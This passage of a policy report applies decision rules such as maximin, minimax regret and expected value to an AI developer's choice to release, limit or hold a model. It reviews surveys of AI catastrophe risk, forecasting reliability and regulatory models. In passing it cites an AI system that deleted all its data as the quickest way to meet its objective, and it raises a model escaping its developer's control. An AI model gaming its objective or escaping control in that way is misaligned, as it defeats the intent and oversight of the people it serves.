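The rules in the table nearly always agreed about flood damage on the Dutch river, but a rule that scores how sharply a plan's results cluster agreed with maximin on only 38 percent of pairs. When the plans were judged by casualties instead of damage, maximin and the best-case rule agreed on 82 percent of pairs, down from 95 percent. In Adelaide, maximin and minimax regret agreed less often than the 50 percent expected by chance.

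McPhail and colleagues explain the differences by breaking each rule into three steps. A rule first leaves the results as they are, converts them into regrets, or marks each as a pass or a fail. It then selects which scenarios to count, such as the worst one or all of them, and finally combines the selected results into one score. Rules that differ in these steps can still rank two plans the same way if one plan is better in every scenario, but they rank them differently when the better plan changes from scenario to scenario.

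The release table contains such a change, because "unsafe" reverses the ranking of the options. Maximin ranks Hold first, then Limited release, then Release. Minimax regret and equal probabilities both put Limited release first and Hold second, so each agrees with maximin on two of the three pairs of options. The best-case rule reverses maximin's ranking. The choice of rule therefore affects which option an analyst would recommend.

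The study also advises on which rule to use. If a system has a hard limit, such as a city that must not run out of water, McPhail and colleagues recommend counting the scenarios in which a plan stays within it. Regret suits people who worry about spending too much on protection they turn out not to need. Where failure would be severe, they recommend more risk-averse rules. That advice does not help much with Release, Limited release and Hold. McPhail and colleagues give maximin and minimax regret the same, highest grade for risk aversion, yet the first selects Hold and the second Limited release. (They exclude info-gap analysis altogether because it tests robustness only around an expected scenario, which they consider unsuitable under deep uncertainty.)

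*How robust is a robust policy?* tests five measures of robustness on European energy policy and recommends using several rules and looking at all the answers. It finds it especially informative to report a policy's average result separately from how widely its results vary. This is good advice for an agency still designing its plans, but a regulator deciding on a release application may end up with two different answers and no way to choose between them.

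### Why settle for good enough?

Many users of robust decision making look for an option that is good enough in as many scenarios as possible. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for choosing something that meets a standard instead of searching for the best. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask why anyone should settle for good enough if a rule could choose the most robust option, and whether the idea sounds plausible only because people implicitly assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also look for a justification in decision theory and voting theory.

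The release decision can be compared to a vote in which each state approves every option whose regret is small enough. If regrets up to 150 are acceptable, all three states approve Limited release, and only two approve Release or Hold. Limited release therefore wins without anyone having to say how likely each state is. This makes sense for a group whose members believe in different scenarios, since each member can accept the result without giving up their own view of the future.

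The result is less appealing with a stricter standard. If the largest acceptable regret is 50, Release and Limited release are each acceptable in two scenarios and Hold in one. Release and Limited release both fail in the "Unsafe" scenario, but a regret of 1000 there counts the same as a regret of 150. Ignoring that difference is a serious fault when a catastrophe is possible. An analyst can avoid it by comparing the actual regrets, but is then no longer settling for an option that is good enough.

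Voting also weights every state equally, which is much like giving each the same probability. The same problem affects any analysis that counts scenarios. Suppose q is 10 percent and everyone agrees that p is between 0.1 and 20 percent. If an analyst tests values of p at equal intervals, Release has the highest expected value in about 17 percent of the cases. If the analyst instead gives each doubling of p the same number of cases, a natural choice for a quantity that might be very small, Release has the highest expected value in about 67 percent. A finding that Release "comes out best in two thirds of scenarios" therefore mostly reflects how the analyst chose the scenarios.

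The odds in the 2003 study have the same weakness. The figure of nearly ten to one depends on treating all the failures as equally likely to one another, and all the successes likewise. In a footnote, Lempert and colleagues say that analysts could use other distributions, and elsewhere they recommend testing whether a conclusion still holds when the probabilities change.

A better defence is that robust decision making does not have to count scenarios. If an option is close to the best in every scenario, its advantage does not depend on how anyone weights them. For p up to 20 percent and q up to 30 percent, Limited release is never more than 33 points behind the best option, while Release can be 146 points behind and Hold 136. That is a strong argument for Limited release within those limits. But somebody had to set the limits, and leaving out a p of 50 percent means judging it too unlikely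 to matter. The objection is therefore partly right. An analyst can avoid giving every scenario a probability, but must still judge, at least roughly, which ones to include.

### From reservoirs to AI models

Water agencies can use these methods partly because they have rainfall records and river simulations that engineers have checked against measurements. Their plans are also easy to revise, and most of the improvement in the Inland Empire case came from checking the plan every five years. A company that has published a model's weights has no comparable way to correct a mistake. The lake is a closer parallel because the damage might be permanent, but a town can add pollution a little at a time and monitor the water. A new AI model may be much more capable than the last, so a small first step may not be possible.

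Climate planners are in between. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*, report that the UN's climate panel has drawn increasingly on methods for deciding under deep uncertainty over 25 years. Still, a model of something people cannot repeat is hard to trust. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, describes DICE, the most popular model of the climate and the economy. Researchers who compared the climate part of its 2016 version with much more detailed climate models found that it was badly calibrated. They could find the error because the detailed models existed, but there is no better-tested simulation of AI misuse to check a simple one against.

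Defenders of robust decision making reply that a model only has to produce a wide variety of plausible futures to test plans against, not predict correctly. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it, and think it safer to include a few impossible futures than to miss an important one. This lower standard for models makes it possible in principle to analyze an AI release, but the analysis will include a great many futures because available information refutes so few claims about advanced AI. Some of these futures will be catastrophic under every option, and in others any caution will turn out to have been needless.

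A model can also be unable to produce the future that matters. Lempert and colleagues considered using International Futures, a respected global simulation, but decided against it. The simulation assumes that markets keep working through the century, so it could not generate a collapse of institutions, whatever numbers they entered, and they could not use it to test whether a policy would prevent one. Similarly, a model of AI misuse might treat each user's attempt to get past the safeguards as independent of the others. It would never generate the future in which one user posts a working method online and thousands copy it, no matter how many times it was run.

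No one seems to have published an analysis of this kind for a decision to release an AI model. People in AI governance have built scenario exercises and small models of particular questions. Some have proposed software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios, including a blockade of Taiwan or the seizure of its chip factories, and test policies against them. Such software could reveal a plan's weak points in advance, but if several organisations built on the same basic model, they would probably all overlook the same dangers.

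Lempert's most recent restatement, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), puts less stress on computing and more on how experts talk to the public. He argues that relying on predictions when surprises are certain can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions, and he recommends using several models, learning as events unfold, and working out solutions with the people affected. For AI, using several models is probably the most useful part, since no single model deserves much confidence. Working out solutions with the people affected is harder when a developer has a few weeks before a launch and keeps its test results secret.

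It is also unclear how much the method improves decisions. The water agency and Congress both used RAND's analysis, which shows that it had influence but not that it led to better decisions, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, lists a fuller evaluation of the method's effectiveness among the work still to do.

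## Estimates of AI catastrophe and what they can support

All the rules described so far assume that nobody can credibly estimate the chance of catastrophe. Yet people often publish such estimates, some of them from large surveys or standing panels of forecasters. If those numbers are good enough, a developer can put one into the release table, calculate expected values and ignore the other rules.

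### Surveys and forecasts up to 2026

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. In spring 2023 the institute tried again with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, as described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) puts the worried group's estimate at 25 percent and the sceptics' at 0.1 percent.

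*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey, also from 2023, of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. So half of this group answered 5 percent or less, which conflicts with Tokson's statement that most AI experts say 10 percent or more. Other participants answered versions of the question about losing control of AI or about the next 100 years.

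The newest large forecast comes from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid.

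| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Middle half: 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Top quarter: 1% or more |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 2026 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% | |
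| Expert panel, rapid progress | 2026 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% | |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because they cover different outcomes and different groups of people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the panel's answers to a related question, how much AI will change society by 2040, from summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-point scale, the average rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. People who expect AI to matter more don't necessarily expect it to be more dangerous, so these increases are weak evidence about their views on catastrophe.

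Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to the audience at a Harvard University event as the AI researchers had answered, and reports a median of around 50 percent before the event. People who attend an event about AI risk are not a random sample of the public. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave much lower estimates. A later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, in March 2026, their average for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

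Individual experts also give personal estimates. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in TIME, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He claims no precision for the figure and uses it to convey that the most basic debates about AI safety are unresolved. He doubts that anyone will settle them in time. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two more estimates: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10 percent within a decade, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if governments neither regulate nor coordinate a slowdown. Averaging these with Irving's figure would be meaningless, because each covers a different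 period and assumes different conditions.

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what people have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many skilled AI researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. But more reading would probably not end the disagreement, since the tournament's participants still disagreed after months of exposure to each other's arguments.

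Language models agree with each other much more closely than people do, which could mislead an official who consults one. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the researchers' question. The median answer was 10 percent, and 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and that models may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. A regulator who consulted several models would therefore mostly get the same published numbers from each.

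### From a century to one release

In the release table, p is the chance that releasing this particular model leads to catastrophe. None of these figures is an estimate of p, because the survey questions were about all of AI, either over decades or with no time limit.

Converting a lifetime risk into a risk per release requires an assumption about how many releases share it. Suppose those releases account for the whole lifetime risk, and each has the same independent chance of catastrophe. The table below shows that chance and the option with the highest expected value, with the chance of "costly to withhold" at 10 percent as before.

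| Releases that share the risk | If the lifetime risk is 10% | If the lifetime risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% each: Limited release | 50% each: Hold |
| 10 | 1.0% each: Release | 6.7% each: Limited release |
| 100 | 0.1% each: Release | 0.7% each: Release |

Someone who accepts Irving's 50 percent estimate but spreads the risk over 100 releases should choose Release, while someone who estimates 10 percent and attributes all of the risk to this model should choose Limited release. The number of releases can therefore matter more than the total probability, and nobody surveys experts about that number. Real releases also differ greatly in risk, and a few very capable models may account for nearly all of it.

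The payoffs may need changing too. If "unsafe" means extinction, a loss of 1000 is surely too small compared with a benefit of 100. If the losses were ten times as large, Release would be best only below 0.4 percent, so Limited release would be the better choice at the 0.7 percent in the bottom row.

Some of the lifetime risk does not depend on whether a developer releases its model. The model might escape the developer's control while still in-house, or a rival might release something just as dangerous a month later. The developer needs to know how much its own release would add to the risk, but a survey about AI in general can't isolate that amount.

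Estimates for a single release are rare. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a step towards them. METR, which evaluates AI models, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI progress would become, and how it would affect society, if a model achieved certain evaluation results. A regulator could use the same design for a release. For example, it could give forecasters a model's scores on biology tests and the time attackers needed to get past its safeguards, then ask for the chance of a catastrophe within a year of release. The answers would still be opinions, but they would be about the release the regulator is considering.

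### Are the numbers better than guesses?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the AI Snake Oil essay that Tokson criticised. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good forecasts, and that forecasters of AI catastrophe have none of these.

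Insurers price car insurance from the accident records of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Estimates can also come from theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should occur. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

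That leaves the forecaster's record, but a forecaster can have an excellent record while putting every remote danger at 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they predict. One always reports it. The other does the same, except when the true probability is below 1 percent, and then reports 1 percent. An observer would need around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores better under one common scoring method, and around a trillion under another.

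Whether this difference affects the release decision depends on the stakes. With the payoffs in the table, the break-even probability is 3.5 percent. Both forecasters' figures, 1 percent and one in a million, are below it, so both favour Release. If the losses in "unsafe" were a hundred times as large, the break-even would be about 0.036 percent, and only the one-in-a-million figure would still favour Release.

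Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They object only to using the estimates in public policy, and accept that companies may find such forecasts helpful for private decisions. That exception is hard to apply to a developer's decision to release AI, since outsiders would bear most of the losses from a catastrophe.

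When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did so in July of that year. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

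The results don't support placing more trust in the experts' higher estimates of extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. So a regulator can't use the record to choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent, as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. But the forecasters underestimated AI progress, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that enthusiasm inflates forecasts, at least for capabilities.

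Tokson responds to the point about past cases by citing precedents for each part of an extinction scenario. AI already outperforms people in chess and some kinds of aerial combat, which bears on whether it might do so generally. A system trained to sort data found that deleting it all was quickest, which bears on whether AI pursues what its makers intended. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have gone extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate.

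The precedents show that each step could happen, but not how likely it is, and multiplying the probabilities compounds the uncertainty. If each of three components had a conditional probability between 10 and 50 percent, the product could be anything from 0.1 to 12.5 percent. That range includes the 3.5 percent at which the choice between Release and Limited release changes. Price is right that people must work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options, but a rough probability can be used as a range, and Price's argument doesn't require reducing it to one number.

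Smaller accidents might eventually provide a better record for estimating the risk of catastrophe. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Such events could help estimate the risk of larger ones, as small asteroid impacts do for large impacts, provided that the same causes produce both. For example, a software error that stops a power grid would be of little help in estimating the risk of an engineered epidemic.

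### When the safety argument may be wrong

A developer may not want to rely on surveys at all. It could instead build a detailed argument that its model is safe and put the chance of catastrophe at, say, one in a million. But the argument itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The full probability is

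P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose the developer's argument has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 5 percent if it were. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about one in 2,000. This is 500 times the developer's figure of one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total. To lower it substantially, the developer would have to make a flaw less likely or show that the risk would be well below 5 percent even if the argument failed.

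A 1 percent chance of a flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide errors into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

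Their main case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis put the risk that an American collider would create a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error per step gives a 0.3 percent chance that something in it is wrong. Two researchers found a gap after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had used the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimated risk to less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore still have a true conclusion, although the corrected figure depends on further models that may also be flawed.

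A physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a black hole from the next collider, at CERN in Geneva, would destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such an estimate is not robust, because the chance that it is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty raises a stated risk of almost zero, because nearly any other value is higher. The same correction lowers estimates close to 100 percent and barely changes one of 10 percent. They also argue that this uncertainty doesn't rule out every action. Even an argument that dropping a pencil is safe might be flawed, but they point out that nobody has a plausible account of how a pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it and not dropping it seem equally risky. People do have plausible accounts of how an advanced AI model could cause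 a catastrophe.

With the usual payoffs, Release remains the best option because one in 2,000, or 0.05 percent, is far below the break-even of 3.5 percent. If the losses in "unsafe" are a hundred times as large, the break-even is 0.036 percent. The correction raises the estimate above that, so Limited release becomes best.

Independent arguments are the best remedy. If a second argument also has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, independently of the first, the chance that both fail is only 0.01 percent, and the total risk drops to about six in a million. The CERN safety analysis used three arguments in this way, each of which applied if the one before it failed. A developer might argue both that its model can't guide someone through making a weapon and that its safeguards would stop the attempt. But if the same test team established both claims with the same methods, a single oversight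 could invalidate both.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends asking experts for belief and plausibility, which are weaker than a probability. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Suppose a player has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one face is known to have a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three hidden faces might have stars too. The gap between the two values comes entirely from ignorance about the hidden faces. A player who judges by the three visible faces would give a probability of 1/3.

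An expert's view of a catastrophe can take the same form, with three numbers that add up to 1: one for evidence that it will happen, one for evidence that it won't, and one for ignorance. Lohn calculates a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, so 50 percent could mean strong evidence on both sides (0.5, 0.5, 0) or very little on either (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Irving's explanation of his figure sounds closer to the second case. Nobody asked the sceptics and the worried group of 2023 for these three numbers, so they might even have had the same number for evidence of catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it.

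The difficulty starts when an analyst combines several experts' opinions. In Lohn's example, two experts are 15 and 20 percent confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, the combined opinion lacks support for catastrophe only where neither expert supplies any, which has a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The combined belief in catastrophe is therefore 0.32 and its plausibility is 1.

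If the remaining 85 and 80 percent are instead confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.68, and the other 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief and plausibility are both 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a belief of 3 percent and a plausibility of 32 percent.

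The same two opinions can lead to different release options, depending on what the analyst assumes about what the experts left unsaid. If belief and plausibility serve as the bottom and top of a range for p, the lowest-expectation rule selects Hold in the first case and Limited release in either version of the second. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always mark the limits of a probability when experts conflict, and acknowledges that the combination rules can give strange results. Dempster's 4.2 percent, for instance, is far below what either expert said. That figure makes sense if the two have independent evidence of safety, but not if they have read the same articles.

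It is still worth asking separately about the evidence for and against catastrophe, and doing so takes little effort. The answers show whether a low estimate comes from good tests or from having no tests. The rules for combining the answers seem less useful, because they add assumptions that are as hard to defend as a probability.

### Asking insurers to price a story

The US government already makes insurers estimate losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The instructions state the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods downwind, and insurers report what they would have to pay.

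*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repeated exercise for estimating AI risks. An agency writes a detailed scenario, and underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and losses. The agency publishes the results and starts again with another scenario. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to design a nerve agent, makes five vials in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride in. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

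The Atlanta precedent supports only half of the proposal, because it has insurers estimate losses but not probabilities. Underwriters can use experience to estimate medical costs and losses from business closures. They have no claims data on attacks by terrorists using AI assistants, so their probabilities would be open to the same criticism as everyone else's. Insurers also have little practice with losses large enough to destroy the insurance industry.

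A scenario that specifies the street and hour of an attack is easier to price, but it is also far less likely than the general kind of attack it represents. To estimate the total risk, analysts would have to add up many such scenarios without counting the same event twice. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details an underwriter needs, and they accept that their method can't remove deep uncertainty, since some disasters will remain unimagined. They do expect it to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because vague fears are harder to defend once someone has to write out each step.

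### Which rules can use this material

Scenario exercises are best suited to rules that need only outcomes and payoffs. Minimax regret selects Limited release if that option loses less than 220 in "unsafe", and Hold if it loses more. The worked example assumes a loss of 150. A scenario exercise could replace that assumption with a serious estimate of how much harm selected users could do before the developer cut them off, without estimating how likely that harm is. Maximin can use the same estimate, with a threshold of 120.

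Decision rules that use a range of probabilities need a credible upper bound on p for a single release, which the surveys do not provide. An interval from 0 to 70 percent for extinction at any time shows how much researchers disagree about AI in general. Conditional forecasts and test results could support an upper bound for a particular model, and correcting for possible flaws in the argument would keep developers from setting it too close to zero. Where that evidence is good, the lowest-expectation rule and alpha-maxmin can be used, and could often settle the choice even if the range remained wide.

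The published medians could also serve as a best estimate in Ellsberg's rule or as the starting point of an info-gap analysis, but only after they are converted to a probability for a single release. Suppose a developer takes 10 percent for the century, divides it among ten releases and gets a p of about 1 percent, with a ceiling of 20 percent. Ellsberg's rule then favours Release only if the developer's confidence in that 1 percent, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above about 0.87. Confidence anywhere near that high would be hard to justify, because the 1 percent depends so heavily on the guess of ten releases.

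## Waiting, testing and repeated releases

A developer can often delay a release decision, and it will face much the same decision again with its next model. This report has so far assumed that the developer must decide immediately and only once. Allowing for delay and repeated decisions changes what the rules recommend, sometimes by more than switching from one rule to another would.

### What waiting is worth

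Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, analyzed irreversible development. Suppose a planner can build on a wild tract of land this year or next, and will know more next year about what the land is worth in its natural state. An analyst who compares the average value of building with the average value of preserving treats both choices as final, but a planner who preserves the land this year can still build on it later.

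The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates this with a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. A planner who waits to find out can then either clear the forest or preserve it. Clearing it then has a total value of 140 either way, while preserving it has a total value of 320 if the information is there and 60 if it isn't. The planner can therefore preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second.

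Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the gain as

option value = E[max(B, P)] − max(E[B], E[P]),

where B and P are the later benefits of building and of preserving, and E is the expected value. In the first term the planner learns the benefits and then picks the larger. In the second the planner picks now, knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk. It exists only because the planner learns something by waiting, as Fisher stresses, so if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, delay gains nothing.

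The option-value argument is strongest for all-or-nothing decisions. When a planner can develop a little now and more later, the prospect of learning does not always favour starting small, so option value is not a general argument for staged release.

Sunstein built a precautionary principle for irreversible harm on this idea. When a harm may be irreversible and better information is coming, he thinks regulators should be willing to pay a premium to keep their options open. But acting early can also cause irreversible losses. In the OECD's example of climate policy, early action may waste money that can't be recovered, while late action may allow irreversible warming. Similarly, withholding an AI model may lead to hospital deaths it could have helped prevent, which are as irreversible as deaths from an epidemic that a released model helped cause.

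### A test that always works

Suppose the developer has a fourth option, which is to wait, run a test that always detects an unsafe model, and release the model to everyone if it passes. The payoff is 100 in "safe", assuming the delay does no harm there, and 0 in "unsafe", because the developer never releases the model. In "costly to withhold", attackers do their 120 points of damage before the test is finished and the model then brings its usual 100, for a total of -20.

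| | Release | Limited release | Hold | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 100 | 70 | 0 | 100 |
| Unsafe | -1000 | -150 | 0 | 0 |
| Costly to withhold | 100 | 60 | -120 | -20 |
| Worst payoff | -1000 | -150 | -120 | -20 |
| Largest regret | 1000 | 150 | 220 | 120 |
| Lowest expected value | -120 | 25 | -12 | 68 |

The last row uses the earlier range of 0.1 to 20 percent for p, the chance of "unsafe", and a 10 percent chance of "costly to withhold". Maximin, minimax regret and the lowest-expectation rule, which had split between Hold and Limited release, now all select the test. So does the Hurwicz rule, unless it gives the worst case no weight. Testing first also dominates Hold, so a regulator who wanted to withhold the model permanently would need a reason that isn't in the table.

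Only a developer who is sure that p is very low could still reasonably object to testing first. Testing first has an expected value of 88 − 100p, and immediate release is worth more when p is below 1.2 percent. If p is 2 percent, knowing whether the model is unsafe before choosing is worth 20 points. Delay loses 12 points, which is the premium in Sunstein's sense, so the test is worth running. If p is 1 percent, the knowledge is worth only 10 points, and the developer should release at once.

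### When the test teaches less

Suppose instead that the test provides no information. Releasing the model after the test then yields 100, -1000 and -20, which is never better than releasing it at the start. Holding it back yields the same payoffs as Hold, and moving to Limited release yields 70, -150 and -60. Maximin therefore selects Hold again and the other two rules select Limited release again, so the three rules agreed earlier only because the test was so good.

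Real safety tests are somewhere in between. Suppose a test misses some share of unsafe models but never fails a safe one, and the developer releases every model that passes. If the loss in the "unsafe" state is averaged over the test's possible results, maximin selects the test as long as it misses fewer than 12 percent of unsafe models. The limit is 15 percent for minimax regret and 21.5 percent for the lowest-expectation rule. Maximin, the most cautious rule, requires the lowest miss rate because without the test it would hold the model back.

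A weak test is more useful to a developer who follows a pass with Limited release. If the test misses 40 percent of unsafe models, the average payoff in "unsafe" is -60, the same as in "costly to withhold". Under maximin, this plan is better than Hold, and it would be even if the test missed almost 80 percent of unsafe models. Under minimax regret, Limited release without the wait is still better, because the delay leads to a regret of 160 in "costly to withhold", while the regret from immediate Limited release never exceeds 150.

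The case for waiting also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed it would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption holds for a laboratory test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. It is much less true of information about how millions of users will try to get past the safeguards, which a developer learns mostly by letting people use the model. In the economist Joshua Gans's (2024) model of how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, people learn about harms only through adoption, which generally favours adopting faster.

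A compulsory waiting period, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has proposed, is therefore hard to judge by its length. A three-month wait could justify considerable harm from withholding the model if evaluators used the time to run a test that catches 95 percent of unsafe models. If nobody studied the model during those months, the wait would only add to that harm.

### Adopting slowly

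The best-known economic model of waiting with AI still uses ordinary expected value. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, every sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and a sector that has switched may then be unable to switch back. If μ is the chance that a disaster is coming and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, each quiet year lowers μ according to

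rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if there is going to be one, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. By this formula, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should switch early, and the most exposed should switch last. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent, because a more capable technology would also do more damage in a disaster.

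The planner in this model is neutral towards risk, so fear of the worst case is not the reason for gradual adoption. The planner delays only to learn something first, because reversing adoption later could not make up for missing that information. Private companies adopt the technology too fast in the model because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman examine is to bar the most dangerous uses until a fixed date and leave other uses unrestricted, which resembles Limited release.

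The length of the delay depends on numbers that are hard to defend. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20 percent by doubling a survey's median of about 10 percent for existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume that society learns at the same speed no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology. If a year without a disaster among very few users is only weak evidence about the risk with a billion users, μ should fall more slowly at first, and the case for small trials that produce evidence becomes stronger. They list such experiments as a topic for future work.

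### A cap on a company that knows more

A regulator may also be unsure what the company knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, apply worst-case reasoning to this problem. In their model, a company scales up a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and privately learns which while doing so. The regulator does not know whether the company will learn quickly, slowly or not at all, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result across every way the company might learn, which is maximin with ways of learning as the states.

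The best guarantee comes from a fixed fee for taking part, no charge for further scaling, and a hard cap. To see why a cap is necessary, suppose a company gains 100 points from the next step if the technology is safe and bears only a tenth of the 1000 points of harm if it isn't. It will continue whenever it puts the chance of harm below 50 percent, but society would want it to stop above about 9 percent. If tests lower one company's estimate to 4 percent and another's to 40 percent, both will continue, and the regulator will see the same behaviour from each. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the second case weak optimism and prove that no schedule of taxes can reliably separate it from the first.

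Below the cap, the company should be free to react to bad news. It is more eager to continue than society is, so if it wants to stop, society would want it to stop too. A tax on every step could make it stop when continuing would be better for everyone.

Without a cap, a company's learning does the most damage when bad news is just likely enough that the company keeps going if it hears none. Under some assumptions about payoffs, the harm to society then has no limit. This is troubling alongside Acemoglu and Lensman's result, because in both models a quiet period makes people more confident. When the danger is a rare and sudden catastrophe, a company can become a little more confident every month and still be far from confident enough.

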